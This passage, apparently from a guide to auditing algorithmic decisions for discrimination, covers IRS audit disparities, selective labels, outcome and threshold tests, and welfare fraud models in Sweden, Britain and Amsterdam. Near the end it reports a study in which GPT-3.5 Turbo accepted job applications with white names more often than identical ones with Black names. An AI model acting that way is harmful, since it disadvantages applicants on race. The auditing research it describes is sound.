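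The weighted estimator put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimator put the gap at 1.34 points. Elzayn and colleagues concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The bounds of Kallus, Mao and Zhou could not even establish which group was audited more often, so this range depends on the evidence about the covariances.

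That evidence comes from voters whose records could be matched, and they may differ from other taxpayers. But the researchers found similar covariances in six other states and comparable disparities in four other tax years. Their main results also stayed largely the same when they estimated race from neighbourhood alone, which avoids BIFSG's independence assumption.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than most taxpayers. That explains only part of the disparity in audit rates, because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. In the main calculation, this difference among claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall disparity, although other reasonable methods gave shares from 32% to 83%.

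Deliberate discrimination probably does not explain the gap among claimants. An automated program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, without human review and without using race.

### Did unpaid tax explain the gap?

The IRS might have audited Black claimants more often because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't show whether they did, because the IRS detects underreporting only on the returns it chooses to audit. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the true outcome is known only for people who received a particular decision.

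The IRS also audits a random sample of returns for research, checking them almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues combined 71,878 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014, with the ordinary ones to estimate audit rates for claimants with similar amounts of underreporting:

Pr(audit | race, amount) = Pr(amount | audit, race) × Pr(audit | race) / Pr(amount | race)

The first term on the right-hand side comes from ordinary audits, the second from the estimates above and the third from the random audits. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but they had a higher estimated audit rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting, including none.

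The researchers then simulated different ways to choose which returns to audit. Each simulation audited about 1.45% of EITC claimants, the same share the IRS audited in 2014. Two simulations assumed perfect knowledge of each taxpayer's errors, and two others used a model that predicted those errors from mostly the same information the IRS has. The rates in the table come from the weighted estimator.

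| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The choice of objective changes which group faces more audits. A system that looks for the largest total underreporting finds people who hide substantial business income, and those who underreport the most are disproportionately not Black. A system that looks for overclaimed credits mostly finds people who wrongly claimed a child. The researchers estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants make this error. They suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute to the gap, because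 an unmarried partner often can't claim a child they help to support.

The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the simulations don't prove what caused the disparity. But public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding ineligible claims, and the simulated model that predicted overclaimed credits produced audit rates close to the actual ones.

Prediction errors seem to add to the disparity. The gap is 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, but 1.75 with predictions. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's identity when the taxpayer is Black.

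If the IRS instead selected returns by predicted total underreporting, audit rates would still be unequal, with other claimants audited almost four times as often as Black claimants. The government would have to decide whether the extra tax recovered justified that difference. These audits would also cost more, at about $370 for a return with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional underreporting detected would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term.

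### What the IRS has done since

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023, four months after the first version of the study. The IRS largely replaced its old selection model for EITC returns in 2024 and planned trials of two machine-learning models, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA. One model predicts who is ineligible for credits, and the other focuses on business expenses, partly to test the study's findings.

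The division that handles most EITC audits also reduced the number it opened by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024. If the IRS had cut audits by the same percentage for every group, Black claimants would still be audited at the same multiple of other claimants' rate.

TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS had begun to use BIFSG itself and had done a preliminary analysis of the new model, but said it was too early to report results because many audits were still open. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

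*Tax Enforcement*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), identified another possible source of bias. The IRS judges its audits partly by how often they change the tax owed, and it counts an audit as a change when the taxpayer doesn't reply. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Using these results to plan future work could therefore direct audits towards people who don't answer letters, whether or not they owe tax. GAO also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations.

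In September 2024 a Treasury advisory group, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), called the agency's changes promising but said it had been unable to assess them thoroughly. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the new administration had put the Treasury's Equity Hub staff on leave in January 2025, probably stalling work on the problem.

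The IRS research group that produces the race estimates also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024. If the racial gap in audit rates has narrowed since, the new model may not be the only reason.

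### Surveys and linked records

An operator can also ask people about their race or sex in a voluntary survey that it keeps separate from the decision. The survey provides people's own answers instead of guesses, and it can cover traits that names don't reveal. However, some people may choose not to answer.

Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, then surveys them about their race or sex. In each group, 200 approved applicants reply, but 100 rejected applicants reply in the first group and only 50 in the second. The approval rates among those who reply are 67% and 80%, although the lender approved half of each group. Asking applicants before they know the result would remove one cause of this error.

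Even an incomplete survey can improve estimates based on names. An auditor can use the survey to check whether the probabilities are accurate and which way the estimators err, as Elzayn and colleagues did with the voter records. They also show that a simple correction based on people of known race can remove much of the error caused by inaccurate probabilities.

Researchers can also link the decisions to race data held elsewhere. In the tax study, Treasury economists did the matching in a separate, restricted environment, left out information about voting and political parties, and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. This hides taxpayers' identities from the wider research team, but taxpayers must still trust the people who do the matching.

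Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. For example, a survey company could record 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else, then split each number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 37 and −36 for a 1. It would send one part to each of two organisations. The lender tells both organisations which applicants it approved, and each adds up its parts for those people. The two totals add up to the number of approved Black applicants, but neither organisation can work out any one person's race unless the two share their individual parts. A real system would also have to withhold totals for very small groups, since a total for one applicant reveals that applicant's answer.

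Technology companies face the same problem when they don't know their users' race. In 2021, for example, Meta researchers published a paper on how the company was working to assess racial fairness across its US products.

### Objections to estimating race

BISG makes more errors for some groups than for others. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that the US census often undercounts minority groups, and that its surname files list only names shared by at least 100 people, which leaves out many minority surnames. The categories are also crude. In the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues had to use their data sources' categories, which counted multiracial people, and Hispanic people of any race, as non-Black.

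Better data can reduce some of these errors. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes a method that uses lists of names associated with each group instead of the census's name frequencies. In tests on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, the method performed as well as standard BISG. The paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon, so such methods may be useful in countries without census tables like America's. Auditors should still check the predictions against people whose group is known, ideally from the population under study, since accuracy among voters doesn't guarantee accuracy among loan applicants.

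A name and address are almost no help in inferring some protected attributes, such as disability, which the US Fair Housing Act covers. Auditors then have to rely on surveys or linked records, and people may be reluctant to disclose a disability to a company that is deciding whether to give them a loan or a job.

Estimating race also creates a risk of misuse. A company that estimates each customer's race could use the results to target or exclude people, and a leak would expose sensitive guesses, many of them wrong. New York bans such estimates in hiring audits, which avoids this danger but leaves gaps in the data.

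Defenders of these methods can reply that auditors need only group totals. The weighted estimator never assigns anyone a race, and Chen and colleagues note that lenders are not allowed to use the imputed race in their decisions. A company can reduce the remaining risk by having a separate team make the estimates, keeping them from decision-makers, and deleting the individual probabilities after the audit.

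## How can an auditor tell whether unequal decisions are wrong decisions?

An operator can answer almost any disparity by saying that the groups differ. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, the second group may have lower incomes or more debt. An auditor can check this by comparing applicants with the same income and debt. But any remaining gap could reflect something the lender considered that is missing from the auditor's data.

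A more direct check is to look at what happened after the decisions. A lender makes a mistake when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and an auditor would like to count these mistakes for each group. However, the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Selective labels

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whether an outcome can be observed. A judge, for example, finds out whether a defendant would miss a court date only by releasing that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the problem in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they choose to investigate. The problem also affects ordinary tax audits.

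Suppose a lender's decision log contains these totals:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 5,400 (90%) | 3,600 (90%) |
| Refused | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Refused but would have repaid | Unknown | Unknown |

The log doesn't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. If none of them would have, the false negative rate (here, the share of good borrowers refused) is zero in both groups, and the lender's defence is sound. If all of them would have, the rate is 43% in the first group and 63% in the second.

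*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that an auditor would have to make two assumptions to get a single answer instead of a range. The first is that, among people with the same recorded details, those refused would have repaid as often as those approved. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

Human decision-makers often violate the first assumption, because a judge may notice things in court that never reach the record. Software that applies a fixed cut-off satisfies it if the log stores everything the software used, since people with the same details then get the same decision for the same reasons. But when such software decides on loans, nobody below the cut-off gets one, so the auditor has no borrowers similar to the rejected applicants to learn from.

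Some evaluations test a model only on people who were approved. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers found that such tests of credit models systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants. In the example, such a test would leave out the half of the 20,000 applicants who were rejected, including anyone who was rejected wrongly.

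### Becker's outcome test

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs outcomes only for the people who were approved. If one group's borrowers repay more often than another's, the lender has probably held that group to a stricter standard. The comparison reverses for decisions that burden people, such as police searches. If searches of one group turn up drugs or weapons less often, officers are probably searching that group on weaker evidence.

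Becker's outcome test doesn't require the auditor to know everything the lender knew. In the example above, approved applicants repay at 90% in both groups, so an auditor using the test would find no double standard, despite the 20-point gap in approval rates.

The test can go wrong because it uses averages. Suppose another lender accurately predicts each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 0.70.

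| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicants | 500 with a 95% chance | 250 with a 78% chance, 250 with a 72% chance |
| Weaker applicants | 500 with a 40% chance | 500 with a 40% chance |
| Approvals, cut-off of 0.70 for everyone | 500 | 500 |
| Repayment rate | 95% | 75% |
| Approvals, cut-off of 0.75 for the second group only | 500 | 250 |
| Repayment rate | 95% | 78% |

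A lender applies the same cut-off to all 2,000 applicants. Approved applicants repay at 95% in the first group and 75% in the second, because those in the first group are far above the cut-off and those in the second are only just above it. An auditor who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that the lender favours the second group, since its approved borrowers default five times as often.

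In the last two rows, the lender does discriminate against the second group, refusing 250 people it would have approved had they belonged to the first. The second group's repayment rate rises only to 78%, so the outcome test still wrongly suggests that the lender favours that group.

Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A double standard affects people near the cut-off (the margin), but the average also includes everyone who cleared it easily.

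### Estimating the cut-offs

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) introduced a threshold test that tries to estimate the cut-offs officers use, and applied it to police searches of drivers in North Carolina. The model assumes that an officer estimates the probability that a driver is carrying contraband and searches if it exceeds a cut-off, which may depend on the driver's race.

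The search rate and the success rate don't determine the cut-off, which is the probability of finding contraband above which officers search a driver. In one example, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% for blue drivers. These rates fit cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be bias against red drivers. If it is easier to tell which blue drivers are guilty, the same rates also fit cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be bias against blue drivers.

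For each racial group in each police department, the model has three unknowns: the cut-off, the average probability of carrying contraband, and how widely that probability varies between drivers. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns but only 800 observed rates. The researchers therefore assume that the average and the spread each combine one effect for race with one for the department. This reduces the unknowns to 606, but racial differences in the average and the spread must then follow the same pattern in every department.

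The data covered 4.5 million stops by the state's 100 largest local police departments from 2009 to 2014.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimates suggest that officers required about half as much suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers as they did to search white drivers. The estimated level of suspicion required was similar for Asian and white drivers, although the outcome test alone would suggest discrimination against Asian drivers because searches of them succeeded less often.

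The tests disagreed most clearly in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test suggests bias against white drivers, because searches of them succeeded less often. The threshold test suggests bias against Black drivers, because it estimates that police searched them when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is probably right, partly because Black drivers may more often have had contraband in plain view. Some searches of Black drivers would then have been very likely to succeed, which would raise their average success rate.

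The model reproduced the observed search rates almost perfectly, and its results changed little when the researchers let cut-offs vary from one stop to the next. But a good fit doesn't prove that the assumptions are true. Goel later acknowledged, in a 2024 paper with Gaebler, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine its estimates. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) says that few practitioners have the statistical training to use the test.

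### Combining two weak tests

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler method: reporting discrimination only if selection rates and outcomes both point to it. In lending, they do when a group is approved less often and its approved members repay more often.

Their proof starts from the assumption that the cut-off for the second group is no higher than for the first. If the second group is better qualified, the lender will approve at least as large a share of it. If it is less well qualified, its approved members will repay no more often than the first group's. Either way, at least one of the two comparisons, approval rates or repayment rates, fails to show bias against the second group. So if both show bias, the second group must face a higher cut-off.

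The proof assumes that as the predicted chance of repayment rises, one group's share of the applicants either keeps rising or keeps falling. This assumption can fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. In an example from the paper, a lender requires the same 50% predicted chance of repayment from everyone, but approves 50% of the red group and 38% of the blue group. Approved red applicants repay 62% of the time, and approved blue applicants 67%. The blue group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both wrongly suggest that the lender is biased against it.

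The evidence on how common such cases are is mixed. Simoiu and colleagues thought a similar case in policing seemed "quite ordinary", but Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on loan defaults, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. In simulations based on these data, their test almost never wrongly flagged a decision-maker. Their evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the lending data included repayment only for people who received loans, which makes that check of the assumption itself subject to selective labels.

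The researchers then examined 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. Their test indicated that 33 of 56 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches, and 32 against Hispanic people. It was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most research on American policing.

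An inconclusive result doesn't rule out discrimination. In the example with the 0.70 cut-off, the combined test is inconclusive both when the lender treats everyone alike and when it discriminates against the second group. The test also doesn't measure how large a double standard is.

Auditors of software have an advantage over people who study police officers, because a decision log can store every score and the actual cut-off. This lets auditors compare outcomes among people who barely qualified. If applicants who score between 0.70 and 0.72 repay at 71% in one group and 80% in another, the software underrates the second group, even though the cut-off is the same. This comparison avoids most of the infra-marginality problem, but it needs a large log to include enough people in such a narrow band, and it provides no information about people with lower scores.

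### Approving some rejected cases at random

The surest way to learn about refused applicants is to approve some of them. The IRS does something similar when it audits random tax returns for research.

Suppose the first lender approves a random 5% of the people it would normally refuse, 200 from the first group and 300 from the second. Of these, 80 people from the first group and 180 from the second repay.

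| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Random approvals | 200 | 300 |
| Repaid | 80 (40%) | 180 (60%) |
| Estimated good borrowers among all those refused | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Good borrowers among those approved normally | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| Estimated false negative rate | 23% | 50% |

The lender's defence now looks weak because the two groups are almost equally creditworthy. About 70% of the first group and 72% of the second would have repaid, yet the lender normally approves 60% of the first and 40% of the second. It refuses half of the applicants in the second group who would have repaid. The outcome test did not detect this because approved applicants repaid at the same rate in both groups.

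The experiment also produces 240 defaults. If each costs the lender $2,000 and each repaid loan earns $300, the net cost is about $400,000. The lender could save money by approving fewer people with very low scores and giving each of them more weight in the calculation. It might also recover the cost by finding good customers it had been turning away.

Borrowers can lose too, since those who default may end up with a large debt and a worse credit record. Smaller loans would limit the harm. But in bail, other people bear much of the risk. Few judges would release a defendant they considered dangerous just to improve an auditor's estimates, and a future victim would have had no say in the decision. An employer auditing a hiring tool could interview a random sample of rejected applicants without having to hire them, although interview ratings are a poor substitute for performance at work.

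Random checks for welfare fraud have a different drawback, because the agency has to investigate people whom nobody suspects to learn the outcome. An investigator may demand their bank statements or visit their homes. But a random draw at least gives everyone the same chance of selection, and the agency can ensure that honest mistakes found this way have no consequences.

### Cases assigned by chance

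Sometimes an auditor can use an experiment that has already happened by chance. Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants, with no systematic difference between the two judges' cases.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge releases | 800 | 700 |
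| Of these, miss a court date | 120 | 105 |
| Lenient judge releases | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, miss a court date | 160 | 130 |
| Extra releases by the lenient judge | 100 | 100 |
| Extra missed court dates | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) |

The last row estimates the risk for defendants whom only the lenient judge would release. Among these borderline cases, white defendants miss court more often, so the judges appear to accept less risk from Black defendants than from white defendants. The ordinary outcome test would not detect this in the strict judge's cases, because 15% of released defendants in both groups miss court.

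Gaebler and Goel describe a 2018 study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang that used the chance assignment of cases in this way to estimate outcomes for people at the margin. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull later extended the idea by using differences between judges to estimate how often each racial group would commit misconduct before trial if judges released everyone. They then compared release rates for defendants of equal risk. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

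That extension requires some extrapolation, because nobody knows whether the 100 white and 200 Black defendants whom even the lenient judge detains in the example would have missed court. The overall share who would miss court if released could be from 16% to 26% for white defendants and from 13% to 33% for Black defendants. A court with many judges, including some who release nearly everyone, would give much narrower ranges.

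*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the same reasoning to prediction models, since someone rejected by one decision-maker might have been approved by another.

This design is easier to justify ethically than random approval because it changes nobody's treatment. But it requires a record of who decided each case, and cases must be assigned to judges at random. The calculation also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If the two judges worry about different things, the lenient judge's extra releases don't identify a set of borderline defendants.

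When a single program uses one cut-off, there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare it with, so an auditor can't apply the method directly. The method could still work where software passes cases at random to human reviewers who differ in strictness, or where an operator has run versions with different cut-offs on similar applicants.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

All of these methods compare decisions with a recorded outcome, which may itself be unfair. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount a well-known example that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Science* in 2019. US health systems used an algorithm to identify patients who needed extra care, but it predicted how much a patient would cost, not how ill the patient was.

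Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care will cost $10,000 for the first and $7,000 for the second, because the second has worse access to doctors. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will put the first patient ahead, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. An auditor who checks the predictions against the bills will find no mistake.

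The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a different outcome, patients' health. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients selected for extra care, and a measure closer to medical need would have raised that to 46.5%. The researchers didn't need complaints from patients, but they did need records of illness as well as cost.

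The same problem can affect criminal justice, where tools often predict rearrest instead of crime. *Ground(less) Truth* also warns that a decision can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a patient correctly flagged as high-risk might receive extra care that prevents the emergency, which would make the prediction look like an error.

In fraud investigations, the people who record the outcome may share the bias an auditor is looking for. Suppose investigators treat a missing document as an oversight when a citizen forgets it and as fraud when an immigrant does. Investigations of immigrants will then seem to succeed more often, and the outcome test will suggest that the system is too lenient towards them.

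### Sweden's parental benefit checks

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select parents for investigation from those who had claimed a benefit for time off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes how journalists obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The agency refused to release the data, but its supervisory body provided them. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

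No model chose the random cases, so they show how often each group makes mistakes. The journalists used them to estimate, for each group, how many of the 977,730 applicants had made no mistake, and then how likely the model was to select those people for investigation.

| Comparison | Selected by the model | Wrongly selected, among people with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Women, relative to men | Over 1.5 times as likely | Over 1.7 times as likely |
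| Foreign background, relative to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| No degree, relative to a degree | Over 3.3 times | Over 3 times |
| Income below the median, relative to above | 2.97 times | Over 3 times |

In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so a difference in mistake rates can't explain why the model selected women more often. Among the applicants the model selected, investigators found mistakes 1.08 times as often in men as in women. This is evidence against another explanation the agency could offer, that more women were among the very highest risks, which averages could hide because the model selected only about 0.5% of applicants. Women were investigated more often, but those investigations found mistakes less often, so both parts of Gaebler and Goel's test point to bias against women.

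The evidence about people with a foreign background is less clear. The model selected them far more often, but it was also right about them 1.2 times as often as about people with a Swedish background, so Gaebler and Goel's test would be inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports found that people with a foreign background made up a larger share of the people the model selected than of the people with mistakes in the random sample.

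The model would have passed the agency's own fairness check. A group failed the first stage only if its share of the selected cases was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have selected about 3.5 women for every man and still passed. Of the groups tested, only people with a degree failed this stage, and they passed the second.

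These data are old, and the journalists couldn't examine the model or combine characteristics to study groups such as immigrant women. The records also don't distinguish honest mistakes from fraud. The agency didn't dispute the analysis, but replied that being wrongly selected was not a disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 and closed it that November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. IMY's decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), records that the welfare agency stopped using the model in summer 2025 and had no plans to resume. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that employers' absence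 data now gave it another way to check claims.

### Britain's benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit. Staff review requests that the model rates as high-risk. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that, after criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

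DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often staff then refused payment. The department counts a referral as correct if staff refused payment.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
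| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but was right about the older group much less often. As with women in Sweden, both comparisons suggest that the model flagged this group on weaker evidence. The figures for people over 65 are far more extreme, with referrals 49 times as likely, but they come from only 0.1% of the data.

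For non-UK nationals, the outcome test alone does not show bias, because the small difference in the share of referrals that were correct could be due to chance. But if the model flags one group twice as often as another, and its flags are correct equally often for both, about twice as large a share of the first group faces an unjustified review.

The department treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, so it was satisfied with the figures for couples. Yet the model referred couples almost as often as single people and was right only a quarter as often. The outcome test would suggest that couples faced a much lower threshold for suspicion. The department's rule misses this possibility because it does not account for the size of the ratios.

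The department already has a better source of evidence, because it also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests. It doesn't tell them which requests the model flagged, so the flags are less likely to influence their decisions. The department used random cases to calculate that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection, but its fairness assessment doesn't break those cases down by age or nationality. If the sample were large enough, that breakdown could show which groups' fraud the model misses and how often it wrongly flags honest claimants in each group.

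The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" but promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, decided to take no further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the department had shown that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can produce a disparity without using the characteristic itself.

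### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its Smart Check model flagged welfare applications for further investigation. In the city's figures for the first version, how biased the model appeared depended heavily on the measure used.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
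|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 35% | 53% |
| Flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants with no problem | 26% | 44% |

The second row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, and the others suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. But caseworkers labelled the applications, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. The 13-point difference could reflect real differences between the applications, the caseworkers' judgement, or both.

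The city decided to equalise the third row because it believed it should spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. Reweighting the training data removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals in tests on past applications. But when the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without finding problems much more reliably than caseworkers had. The city shelved it that November.

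Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, not with a random sample. That comparison could show whether the model was fairer than the old process, but not how often each group's applications had problems. The live trial was still valuable because the city would not have discovered the reversal from its historical data.

### Do fairness statistics ask the right question?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, has become sceptical of judging systems by comparing groups. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that people who make these comparisons take a system's purpose for granted. One of his examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for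 white defendants. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if the two rates were equal, since courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit.

Narayanan similarly argues that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit without predicting performance at work. A tool that scored everybody at random would have no racial bias, but employers would have no good reason to use it, and applicants would still have to complete its assessment. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but to Narayanan's knowledge none has let outsiders test whether its tool's predictions are accurate. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background.

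This objection is strong against treating equal rates as proof that a system is acceptable, but weaker against measuring the rates at all. Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics can be useful diagnostics, and credits public scrutiny of bias with some improvements, such as Amazon's decision to scrap its biased résumé screener. In the health care case, comparing Black and white patients revealed that the problem was the algorithm's purpose.

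Collecting better data on outcomes also helps address Narayanan's concern about whether these tools work at all. A lender that approves a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse learns both whether its scores predict repayment and whether they are fair. An employer can't establish either about its hiring tool unless it checks how its hires perform.

Some questions about a system's purpose have no statistical answer, such as whether a city should inspect people's bank statements to find minor errors in welfare applications. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors keep comparing error rates between groups, but also report who chose the system's objective, what alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation. They want the people affected to have a say in that objective before anyone deploys the system.

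## What do tests with matched inputs show?

Outcome tests are hard to apply to hiring tools, but a matched-input test doesn't require outcome data. The auditor changes only the signal of a protected attribute in an application, usually the applicant's name, and compares the system's outputs for the two versions. Both versions describe the same qualifications, so merit can't explain any difference between the outputs.

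A matched-input test doesn't depend on complaints, because the auditor submits both versions of an application and sees both results. It addresses whether the decision would have been different if only the tested characteristic had changed, which a rejected applicant's file doesn't show.

A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so researchers who test human recruiters also vary other details and rely on large samples to even out those differences. Software that handles each request separately processes the second version without access to the first, so an auditor can run the same case twice with only the name changed, and repeat this for thousands of cases.

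### Measuring the gap between pairs

If the system makes yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with two different results affect the gap. Suppose there are n pairs. The system accepts only the first group's version in b of them and only the second group's version in c of them. Then:

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of invented job applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The model accepted only the application with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white names (510/24,024), with a standard error of about 0.155 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8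 to 2.4.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the model accepted half of all applicants, an experiment with 24,024 different people in each group would have a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points, three times that of the paired test.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advert, so they also calculated the interval by resampling whole adverts, and it barely changed. For a system that produces scores, the auditor averages the differences within pairs. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

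GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of the pairs, but that figure doesn't measure bias, because language models can answer the same request differently each time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which six models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of identical reruns. Such random changes should go both ways about equally often, so they make the measured gap less precise without shifting it either way. But an auditor who reports how often answers changed needs to rerun some unchanged cases for comparison.

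### Fictitious applicants and human recruiters

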